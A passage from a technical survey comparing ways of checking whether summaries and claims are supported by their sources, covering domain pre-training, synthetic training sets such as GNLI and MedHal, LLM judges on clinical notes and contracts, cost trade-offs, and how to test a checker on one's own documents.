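That matching often goes wrong. Zeng and colleagues checked every match that two common tools made for 40 answer options. Only 64 of MetaMap's 180 matches (36%) and 57 of scispaCy's 122 (47%) were correct. Romanov and Shivade had relied on MetaMap, as had Sharma and colleagues, so many of the concepts both groups added may have been wrong or too general to help.

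Short texts are especially hard to match to concepts because they give little context. In one published system, scispaCy found no concept in 59% of answer options, compared with 3% of the longer questions. MedNLI's hypotheses average only six tokens, so they may be similarly hard to match.

Many of the studies also used only a small part of UMLS. Three of the systems kept just two of its vocabularies, which left about one matched concept per question. Zeng and colleagues therefore think nobody has yet tested the database fairly. Better matching might produce larger gains, but the published results give little reason to try a terminology before domain pre-training.

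### Synthetic pairs from many fields

Another approach is to train one classifier on many kinds of text so that it handles new fields better. *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* tested this in 2024 with GNLI, a set of about 685,000 pairs. A large language model proposed types of text, the researchers chose 38 of them, including medical text, legal documents and research abstracts, and the model wrote premises for each type. A second model, tuned on MNLI, then wrote a hypothesis and a label for each premise.

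Three sizes of Google's T5 model learned from either GNLI or MNLI. The test was TRUE, a benchmark of 11 collections in which people had labelled the factual consistency of summaries, dialogue replies, fact-checking claims and paraphrases. The figures are average AUROC, in per cent:

| Model | Parameters | Trained on MNLI | Trained on GNLI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 small | 60 million | 63.5 | 72.1 | 8.6 |
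| T5 large | 770 million | 77.8 | 84.7 | 6.9 |
| T5 XXL | 11 billion | 82.8 | 85.8 | 3.0 |

Small models gained most, which is useful because they take less compute to run. But TRUE has no dataset devoted to medicine or law, so these gains don't show that GNLI helps with specialised text.

Better evidence comes from 490 human-labelled GNLI pairs drawn from all the types of text. On these, GNLI training beat MNLI training by 1.8 points for the small model and 1.4 for the large one, but lost by 0.6 for the largest. With so few pairs, differences this small could be due to chance. MNLI training was still slightly better on MNLI itself.

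GNLI shares some of MNLI's weaknesses. Its premises are short, averaging 21 words in one half of the dataset and 60 in the other. Its automatic labels matched the majority label from three annotators only 80% of the time.

In one published legal example, the premise voids any attempt to assign rights under an agreement "other than as provided herein", and the hypothesis is that the agreement lets any party reassign its rights. The pair is labelled a contradiction, but another clause might allow such reassignment. Exceptions of this kind also caused many of the errors on ContractNLI.

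Classifiers have done better when trained on data designed for consistency checking. TrueTeacher consists of news summaries written by language models and labelled by a larger model. The largest T5 scored 88.1 on the TRUE benchmark after training on TrueTeacher, compared with 85.8 after training on GNLI.

Several later projects also generate examples of the task they want a model to perform. *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025) describes GNLI alongside fact-checking data that language models write in several steps, and Lin and colleagues' altered peer reviews are an example from science. The GNLI researchers did not release their data, so anyone who wants to use it must regenerate it.

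### Synthetic errors in medical text

*MedHal* (Lamarche, Mehenni and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026) is the largest medical dataset of this kind. It contains true and false statements made from exam questions, clinical notes, research summaries and MedNLI pairs. For instance, a note that gives a patient's age as 10 yields the false statement that the patient is 16. The balanced version has 452,241 statements. Two doctoral students in medical fields checked 400 examples and judged 86% and 96% of the labels valid.

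Lamarche and colleagues tested a PubMedBERT model trained on both MNLI and MedNLI on the MedHal benchmark. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.58, not far above the 0.50 that guessing can reach. So entailment training on everyday and clinical sentence pairs was not enough, even with biomedical pre-training. Many of MedHal's source texts are long, and PubMedBERT, like BERT, has a 512-token limit.

Fine-tuning on MedHal improved larger models and took about 100 hours of processor time per model. Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, rose from 0.70 to 0.90. HallOumi-8B, a version of the same model built to check claims against sources, rose from 0.37 to 0.90. Qwen3-8B rose from 0.76 to 0.89.

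These figures come from test data built the same way as the training data. The exam questions, a third of the balanced set, have no source text, so they test medical knowledge instead of consistency. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the false statements and filtered them, keeping only those on which its own classification matched the intended label. This filtering favours Llama-3.3-70B, which scored 0.87 without fine-tuning.

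The more useful evidence comes from three smaller sets that clinicians or medical students labelled or wrote errors for. One has 170 statements from summaries of doctor-patient conversations, one has 328 sentences from clinical notes, half with a deliberate error, and one has 248 summaries of patient notes. Each cell gives the macro-F1 before and after fine-tuning on MedHal:

| Model | Conversation summaries | Notes with planted errors | Patient-note summaries |
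|---|---|---|---|
| HallOumi-8B | 0.44 → 0.64 | 0.83 → 0.98 | 0.46 → 0.69 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.54 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.98 | 0.50 → 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 → 0.63 | 0.95 → 0.98 | 0.65 → 0.63 |
| MedLlama3-8B | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.62 → 0.62 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.34 → 0.37 | 0.79 → 0.90 | 0.54 → 0.27 |
| PubMedBERT (MNLI and MedNLI) | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.43 |

The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.05 to ±0.08 on the two sets of summaries, so most of the small differences there are not meaningful. HallOumi improved clearly on all three sets, and Llama-3-8B on two. Qwen3-8B hardly changed on either set of summaries, which are the closest to real use. The original models had two worked examples in their prompts and the fine-tuned ones had none, so the comparison slightly favours the originals.

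The two models with earlier medical training, MedLlama3 and OpenBioLLM, improved the least on the expert-labelled sets, and each got worse on one of them. Lamarche and colleagues suspect that the new training interfered with the earlier training. Training a chatbot to answer medical questions may therefore be a worse starting point than the plain pre-training behind PubMedBERT.

MedHal's false statements may also differ from the errors in real summaries. Lamarche and colleagues discarded MedNLI's neutral pairs, and most of the false statements that come with a source contradict it outright. Real summaries also add details that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as an invented diagnosis. Training mainly on contradictions gives a detector few examples of this error, which may explain the weak results on conversation summaries.

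### Which remedy has the best evidence?

Domain pre-training followed by fine-tuning on pairs from the same kind of document is the best-supported repair. It did best at equal model size on MedNLI and by a wide margin on SciFact. Pre-training alone was not enough for Miura and colleagues' radiology classifier, which still needed radiology pairs to do well on X-ray reports. Lin and colleagues' fine-tuned models show that training on the exact task can also work without domain pre-training, at least on errors like those in the training data.

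The number of labelled pairs each remedy needs is less certain, since no study has run all of them on the same test:

| Remedy | Labelled pairs from the field | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday claims first, then the field's own | 45 | F1 of 54.5 on SciFact, or 63.3 with rule-labelled science as well |
| The same | 1,109 | F1 of 67.9, or 72.5 with rule-labelled science |
| Domain pre-training, then the field's pairs | 484 | 76% accuracy on SciFact, with 21 of 37 false claims caught |
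| The same | 11,232 | 90% accuracy on MedNLI |
| Terminology | as many as the classifier needs without it | under 1 point on a biomedical model |
| Synthetic pairs from many fields | none, but about 300,000 synthetic ones | 3 to 9 points on TRUE, no clear gain across fields |
| Synthetic errors from one field | few or none, but up to 450,000 synthetic ones | 0.90 on similar data, uneven gains on expert-labelled sets |

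Chundru and Biswas suggest that about 5,000 labelled examples are enough for a usable detector. On HaluEval, their DeBERTa reached an F1 of only 0.01 with 2,100 training examples but 0.70 with 5,300. That threshold probably reflects their training schedule more than the task. Three passes through 2,100 examples in batches of 16 update the model only about 400 times, and better-prepared models have learned from far fewer examples.

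Even a thousand or more labelled examples can be too few, as they were for the DeBERTa entry in the COLIEE competition and for BioBERT on NLI4CT's clinical trial statements. Both tasks require reasoning about exceptions or numbers, so a classifier probably needs more examples to judge contracts or trial reports than to judge short factual claims.

Every remedy also needs a labelled test set from the texts the classifier will check, even if the training pairs are synthetic. About 100 unsupported claims are enough to estimate the share the classifier catches to within roughly ten percentage points, and a similar number of supported claims is enough to estimate its false-alarm rate.

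## Do large language models make a domain classifier unnecessary?

Large language models make a domain classifier unnecessary for many consistency checks. A current model often checks specialised text about as well as a classifier trained on the field, and it needs no labelled pairs. A trained classifier can still do better where the same questions recur in every document, and small models cost far less to run for millions of checks. All of these checkers make enough mistakes that users should first test them on their own documents.

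### How a judge differs from a classifier

An LLM judge takes the source, the claim and written instructions, and returns a verdict. Its training text includes a great deal of medicine, law and science, and so covers most of a field's terms and many of the facts that documents leave out.

While building FactEHR, Munnangi and colleagues asked GPT-4o, which had no clinical fine-tuning, whether each premise entailed its hypothesis. It was right on 91.9% of MNLI pairs and 90.6% of MedNLI pairs, so its accuracy fell by only about one percentage point on clinical text, compared with 21 to 29 points for Romanov and Shivade's transferred classifiers. The test was easier than Romanov and Shivade's because it merged neutral and contradiction into one label, so always answering "not entailed" would get about two-thirds of the pairs right.

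GPT-4o rejected about a quarter of the MedNLI pairs that doctors had labelled as entailment, and these rejections made up most of its errors. Some of the rejections would be correct in a consistency check, because MedNLI counts a doctor's inferences as entailments.

Length is also less of a problem for LLM judges. Discharge summaries in FactEHR average about 2,250 tokens, over four times BERT's input limit. An LLM judge can process the whole note without splitting it into sentences, which can obscure whom each sentence is about.

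The user can also tell an LLM judge what "supported" means. The prompt in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) has three labels. A claim is supported if the reference text states or entails it, and contradicted if the reference gives a different value, drug or degree of certainty. Anything else is "not addressed", however plausible, and the prompt forbids using outside clinical knowledge. *CARE* (2026) adds a "partial" label for statements that have a basis in the record but blur its timing or certainty. A classifier would need a new set of labelled pairs to apply a new standard.

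### Splitting a text into claims

A summary sentence often contains several claims, only one of which is wrong. "The patient takes 5 mg of warfarin daily for a clot in the right leg" can be split into claims about the drug, the dose, how often the patient takes it, the reason for it and the leg. If the clot was in the left leg, the claim about the leg fails and the others pass, whereas in the full sentence the error is only one word in fifteen.

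Developers usually have a large language model do the splitting and then judge each claim against the source. With C as the set of claims and d as the source document, the score is the share of claims that the source entails:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}[d \models c]$$

The bracket is 1 if d entails c and 0 otherwise. Checking claims from the source against the summary, instead of the reverse, measures what the summary leaves out. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) scores rewritten hospital notes in both directions.

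The score depends on which model splits the text into claims. Munnangi and colleagues had four models split the same notes. On discharge summaries, OpenAI's o1-mini produced 1.55 claims per sentence and Meta's Llama-3-8B produced 0.60. A summary with one false claim scores 90% if one model splits it into ten claims and 95% if another splits it into twenty, so scores that rely on different splitting models aren't comparable.

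Splitting can also lose information. Medical experts reviewed the lists of claims for 20 notes and found only one complete. The test was strict, since a list failed if it missed any detail, such as the fact that an effusion had grown. But even some lists with over 200 claims had gaps. A false statement that the splitter leaves out is never checked, so it can pass.

The problem is probably smaller in a consistency check, which splits only the summary into claims, not the much longer source. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 compared 20 discharge summaries with the claims extracted from them and rated 19 of the 20 claim lists at least 4 out of 5 for faithfulness, though a clinician might have been stricter.

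Claims must also make sense on their own. In the expert review, about 12% of GPT-4o's claims did not. For example, a judge can't check "It is left sided" without knowing what "it" refers to.

### GPT-4o against clinicians

FactEHR is the most detailed test of an LLM judge on clinical notes. Its 2,168 notes come from hospitals in Boston, San Francisco and Stanford, and include nursing notes, progress notes, procedure notes and discharge summaries. Pairing the notes with the four models' lists of claims gave 987,266 entailment pairs. In about half, the note is the premise and a claim is the hypothesis; in the rest, the list of claims is the premise and a sentence from the note is the hypothesis.

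GPT-4o labelled every pair. Seven people with clinical training, from medical students to board-certified physicians, labelled a random sample of 1,036. They were to accept a hypothesis only if they could infer all of it from the premise. For example, "Left pleural effusion increased from prior scan" supports the claim that there is an effusion on the left, but not the claim that a CT scan showed it growing, because the premise doesn't mention CT.

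GPT-4o accepted 96.1% of the pairs that the experts accepted, but the experts had labelled the claim unsupported in 13.7% of the pairs that GPT-4o accepted.

The share of unsupported pairs that it caught is less encouraging, at 64.7%. Together with the overall accuracy of 86.7%, this implies that about 70% of the pairs were supported. The approximate counts are then:

| | GPT-4o accepted | GPT-4o rejected |
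|---|---|---|
| Experts accepted | 698 | 28 |
| Experts rejected | 109 | 201 |

GPT-4o was about four times as likely to accept a pair wrongly as to reject one wrongly. If 95% of the claims were supported, the same error rates would raise its precision to about 98%, but it would still miss a third of the unsupported claims.

Some of these errors are matters of opinion. On pairs that two experts labelled, their agreement was 0.67 (Fleiss' kappa). With 70% of pairs supported, this means the two experts gave the same label about 86% of the time, roughly as often as GPT-4o matched an expert.

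### Newer judges

GPT-4o dates from 2024. Several 2026 papers test newer models, but most cover slightly different tasks, so they don't show exactly how much LLM judges have improved.

The closest comparison is in *MedProbeBench* (2026), where GPT-4.1 decided whether cited references supported 200 medical claims. Its precision was 87.3% and its recall 85.6% against the majority vote of three senior medical experts. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini agreed with each of two experts about as well as they agreed with each other. But the experts' kappa was only 0.52 on one task and 0.66 on the other, so no judge could have agreed closely with both.

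Large language models still have trouble with technical terms. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) compared Google's Gemini 3 Flash with a physician on 500 medical answers. The model and the physician agreed well on whether an answer contained invented entities, such as a drug or study (a kappa of 0.75), but much less well on whether it misapplied a real medical term (0.42).

LLM judges also have trouble finding omissions. In *CareTransition-Audit* (2026), a clinician and eleven models answered 46 questions about the completeness of each of 50 discharge summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reached a kappa of about 0.5 with the clinician. On patients' histories and examinations, agreement was close to zero for all eleven models, which overlooked gaps that the clinician had marked. How well a model checks claims is therefore a poor guide to how well it finds omissions.

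### A trained classifier on contracts

Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026), in *Breaking Bureaucracy*, retrained Koreeda and Manning's BERT classifier on contracts and compared it on ContractNLI with ten current open models that had no such training. The classifier got 86.9% of the labels right. The best open model, Google's Gemma-4 26B, got 81.2%, or 82.7% with different output settings.

The larger commercial models do not clearly beat the classifier either. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested each model 12 times on one statement for each of 30 contracts. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 86.7% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 76.4%. On another 93 contracts, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84.7%. The 30-contract test is too small to rank the models reliably.

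The comparison gives the classifier an advantage, because it had seen each of the dataset's 17 fixed statements hundreds of times in training. It would not have that advantage with a new claim in a summary. Gemma was also better at finding contradictions, with an F1 of 0.44 against 0.36, although both scores are low.

The choice between a classifier and a prompted model is similar for other kinds of text. Fine-tuned detectors did far better than prompted models on the inserted errors in HalluPeer, but they raised many more false alarms on genuine reviews than Claude Opus 4.7 did. A classifier is most useful when a company has thousands of labelled examples of the exact question it needs to answer.

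### Medical models and general models

*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether large language models with extra medical training are the best judges of medical text, using 10,000 questions about medical research. A language model wrote a false answer to each question, and a filter favoured answers that fooled at least one of three other models.

With the relevant research text in the prompt, the general models had an average F1 of 0.784 and the medical models 0.660. Without it, the averages were almost equal, at 0.533 and 0.522. GPT-4o, which Pandit and colleagues left out of the averages because of its size, scored 0.877 with the text.

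The averages exaggerate the harm from medical training, because two of the four medical models account for most of the gap. Med42 and OpenBioLLM are both medical versions of Llama-3-8B. Med42 scored 0.797 with the text, the same as the general Llama-3.1-8B. OpenBioLLM scored 0.424 with the text, which was worse than its score without it. OpenBioLLM also got worse on one of MedHal's expert-labelled sets after fine-tuning. Medical training doesn't always make a model worse at reading a source, but none of these models clearly benefits from it.

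Pandit and colleagues also let the models answer "not sure". On questions without the text, this raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.737 to 0.795, but GPT-4o gave a definite answer to only 34% of them. A hospital that used this option would have to send the other two-thirds to a person. OpenBioLLM and BioMistral, another medical model, almost never answered "not sure".

### Combining a classifier with a judge

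Since classifiers and judges make different mistakes, requiring both to accept a claim should catch more errors. *FActBench* (Afzal, Vladika and Matthes, 2025) tried this on medical texts written by six language models. It split each text into claims and checked them with GPT-4o mini and a DeBERTa classifier trained on many general datasets. Claims that failed against the source got a second check against Wikipedia, so the results measure truth as well as consistency.

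People with medical backgrounds scored 80 of the texts, 20 for each task, from 1 to 100 for factual correctness. The other columns give the percentage of claims accepted:

| Task | GPT-4o mini | DeBERTa | Both | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research articles | 96.9 | 85.4 | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| Summaries for lay readers | 97.6 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 88.7 |
| Answers based on supplied text | 100.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 87.3 |
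| Answers without a source | 88.2 | 31.6 | 31.3 | 62.7 |

Afzal and colleagues conclude that, when there is a source, the most reliable method is to require both DeBERTa and GPT-4o mini to accept a claim. But most of the benefit comes from DeBERTa, because GPT-4o mini accepted nearly every claim. On answers based on supplied text it accepted all of them, so the combined verdict was the same as DeBERTa's. The table also compares only averages, so a checker that wrongly rejected ten good claims and wrongly accepted ten bad ones would match the experts' average exactly.

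### Cost, speed, privacy and repeatability

GPT-4o's labels for FactEHR cost $10,163, or about one cent per pair. Prices have fallen since, but small models are still much cheaper. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with five "decision models", which choose between given answers and return a probability for each instead of writing text. One test used 2,675 responses to general questions and summarising tasks, each with its source.

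| | GPT-6 Sol | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Unsupported responses missed | 5.9% | 31.5% |
| Good responses wrongly flagged | 28.8% | 3.2% |
| Cost of the whole test | $10.97 | $0.09 |
| Average time per response | 2.0 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

The two models have the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-6 Sol raises more false alarms and Perplexity Decider misses more errors. Based on these error rates, about 4% of the responses that GPT-6 Sol passed were bad, compared with 15% for Perplexity Decider. GPT-6 Sol would be the better choice for discharge summaries, where a missed error could harm a patient, as long as someone has time to review the false alarms.

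Privacy is a weaker argument for classifiers than it used to be. Many hospitals and government agencies can't send documents to an outside company, but they can now run a large language model themselves. Baratov and colleagues compressed their ten models to fit on fairly inexpensive consumer hardware, because the inspectors they hope to help handle confidential files.

Small models still give more repeatable results. A classifier with fixed weights gives the same verdict on the same pair every time, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same label all 12 times on only 25 of the 30 statements. Some of the 12 requests were worded differently, and small changes can matter. Asking for the same 17 labels in a different order lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy by 11 points. Consistent labels can also be wrong. GPT-6 Astra gave the same label all 12 times on 28 of the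 30 statements, but that label was wrong for six of them.

Software can handle the simplest checks without a language model. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) used fixed rules for numbers, negation and dates to compare summaries with patient records. On 3,786 claims, the rules reached a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82.

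### A classifier as a first screen

When there are too many pairs for a large language model to judge, a classifier can select which ones it should judge. Brackin used this approach to look for privacy policies that contradict themselves, for instance by promising not to sell data and then describing sales to advertisers. The 123 policies collected in 2026 gave 95,585 pairs of a promise and a practice. Simple filters reduced these to 3,965, and a DeBERTa classifier trained on SNLI and MNLI flagged 704 as contradictions. After a further similarity filter, a panel of three large language models judged 293 pairs and confirmed 32 by majority vote. The whole process cost about $8 in fees.

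The classifier was a poor filter, both missing contradictions and flagging pairs that had none. Across this collection and an older one, the panel unanimously rejected 562 pairs that DeBERTa had scored above 0.95 for contradiction. One pair combined a promise not to share video data with a statement that the company shares usernames and email addresses.

The classifier also missed most of the pairs that the panel confirmed in a pilot comparing longer passages. The panel judged pairs regardless of their score and confirmed 126, of which 112 (89%) were below the classifier's threshold. Shorter statements may have reduced this loss, but Brackin didn't measure it again. The panel's verdicts are also uncertain, because no independent expert has checked them. In the same pilot, a human reviewer considered 45 of 71 flagged pairs genuine, while the panel dismissed 57 of the 71.

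These results suggest using a classifier cautiously in a combined pipeline:

1. A language model splits the summary into claims, and a second pass checks that none is missing.
2. A program searches the source for every number and name in the claims and flags any it can't find.
3. The classifier scores each claim against the most relevant passages. It settles only the claims with very high scores, using a threshold chosen on labelled examples from the same kind of document.
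4. A large language model judges the remaining claims against the full source, with a written definition of "supported".
5. A person reads the claims that fail, along with a random sample of those that pass, including some that only the classifier has seen.

The third step is often not worth having. At GPT-6 Sol's price in Liu and colleagues' test, 100,000 checks would cost about $410. A classifier that settled 70% of them would save about $290 but would miss some errors that share most of their words with the source. Screening makes more sense for millions of checks, or when every statement must be compared with every other, as in Brackin's study.

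### Testing a checker on your own documents

The most useful number is the share of passed claims that really have support. To estimate it, draw a random sample of the claims that the checker passed and have an expert compare each with the source. If the share is p and the sample has n claims, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Halving the margin takes four times as many claims. At a precision of 0.86, the margin is 6.8 points with 100 claims and 3.4 with 400. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini agreed with trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 scoring items, for which the formula gives a margin of 0.7 points.

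The formula is unreliable for small samples with few errors. *One note in three* (2026), a study of errors in notes written by AI software, reports that reviewers upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, or 95%. The formula would give a range of 86% to 104%. The Wilson interval, which suits such cases better, is 77% to 99%.

It is best to take only one or two claims from each document, because errors in the same summary often share a cause. The reviewer should see the source beside the claim, but not the checker's verdict. *One note in three* cites a software vendor's study in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. Some of the automated findings may have been false alarms, but the clinicians probably missed errors too.

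A random sample may contain very few dangerous errors, so a second test should create some. Take claims that the source supports, change one detail in each, and run the checker on both versions:

| Change | Source | Supported claim | Edited claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | "Warfarin 5 mg daily" | The patient takes 5 mg of warfarin a day. | The patient takes 50 mg of warfarin a day. |
| Negation | "No pleural effusion" | There is no fluid around the lungs. | There is fluid around the lungs. |
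| Certainty | "Possible pneumonia" | The patient may have pneumonia. | The patient has pneumonia. |
| Exception | "No disclosure, except to employees" | The company may tell its employees. | The company may not tell its employees. |

The checker gets a pair right only if it passes the supported claim and rejects the edited one. A checker that passes everything would get half the claims right but none of the pairs.

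A language model can write the edits, but a person should check them, since changing "daily" to "every morning" may leave a claim true. For HADTest, one of the datasets Liu and colleagues used, GPT-4o inserted one error into each response and two annotators confirmed it.

Each kind of change needs to be counted separately. If a checker catches all of 25 altered doses, it could still be missing up to about 11% of such errors. With 100 altered doses and no misses, that limit falls to about 3%. The same pairs can be rerun whenever the provider updates the model or someone rewrites the prompt.
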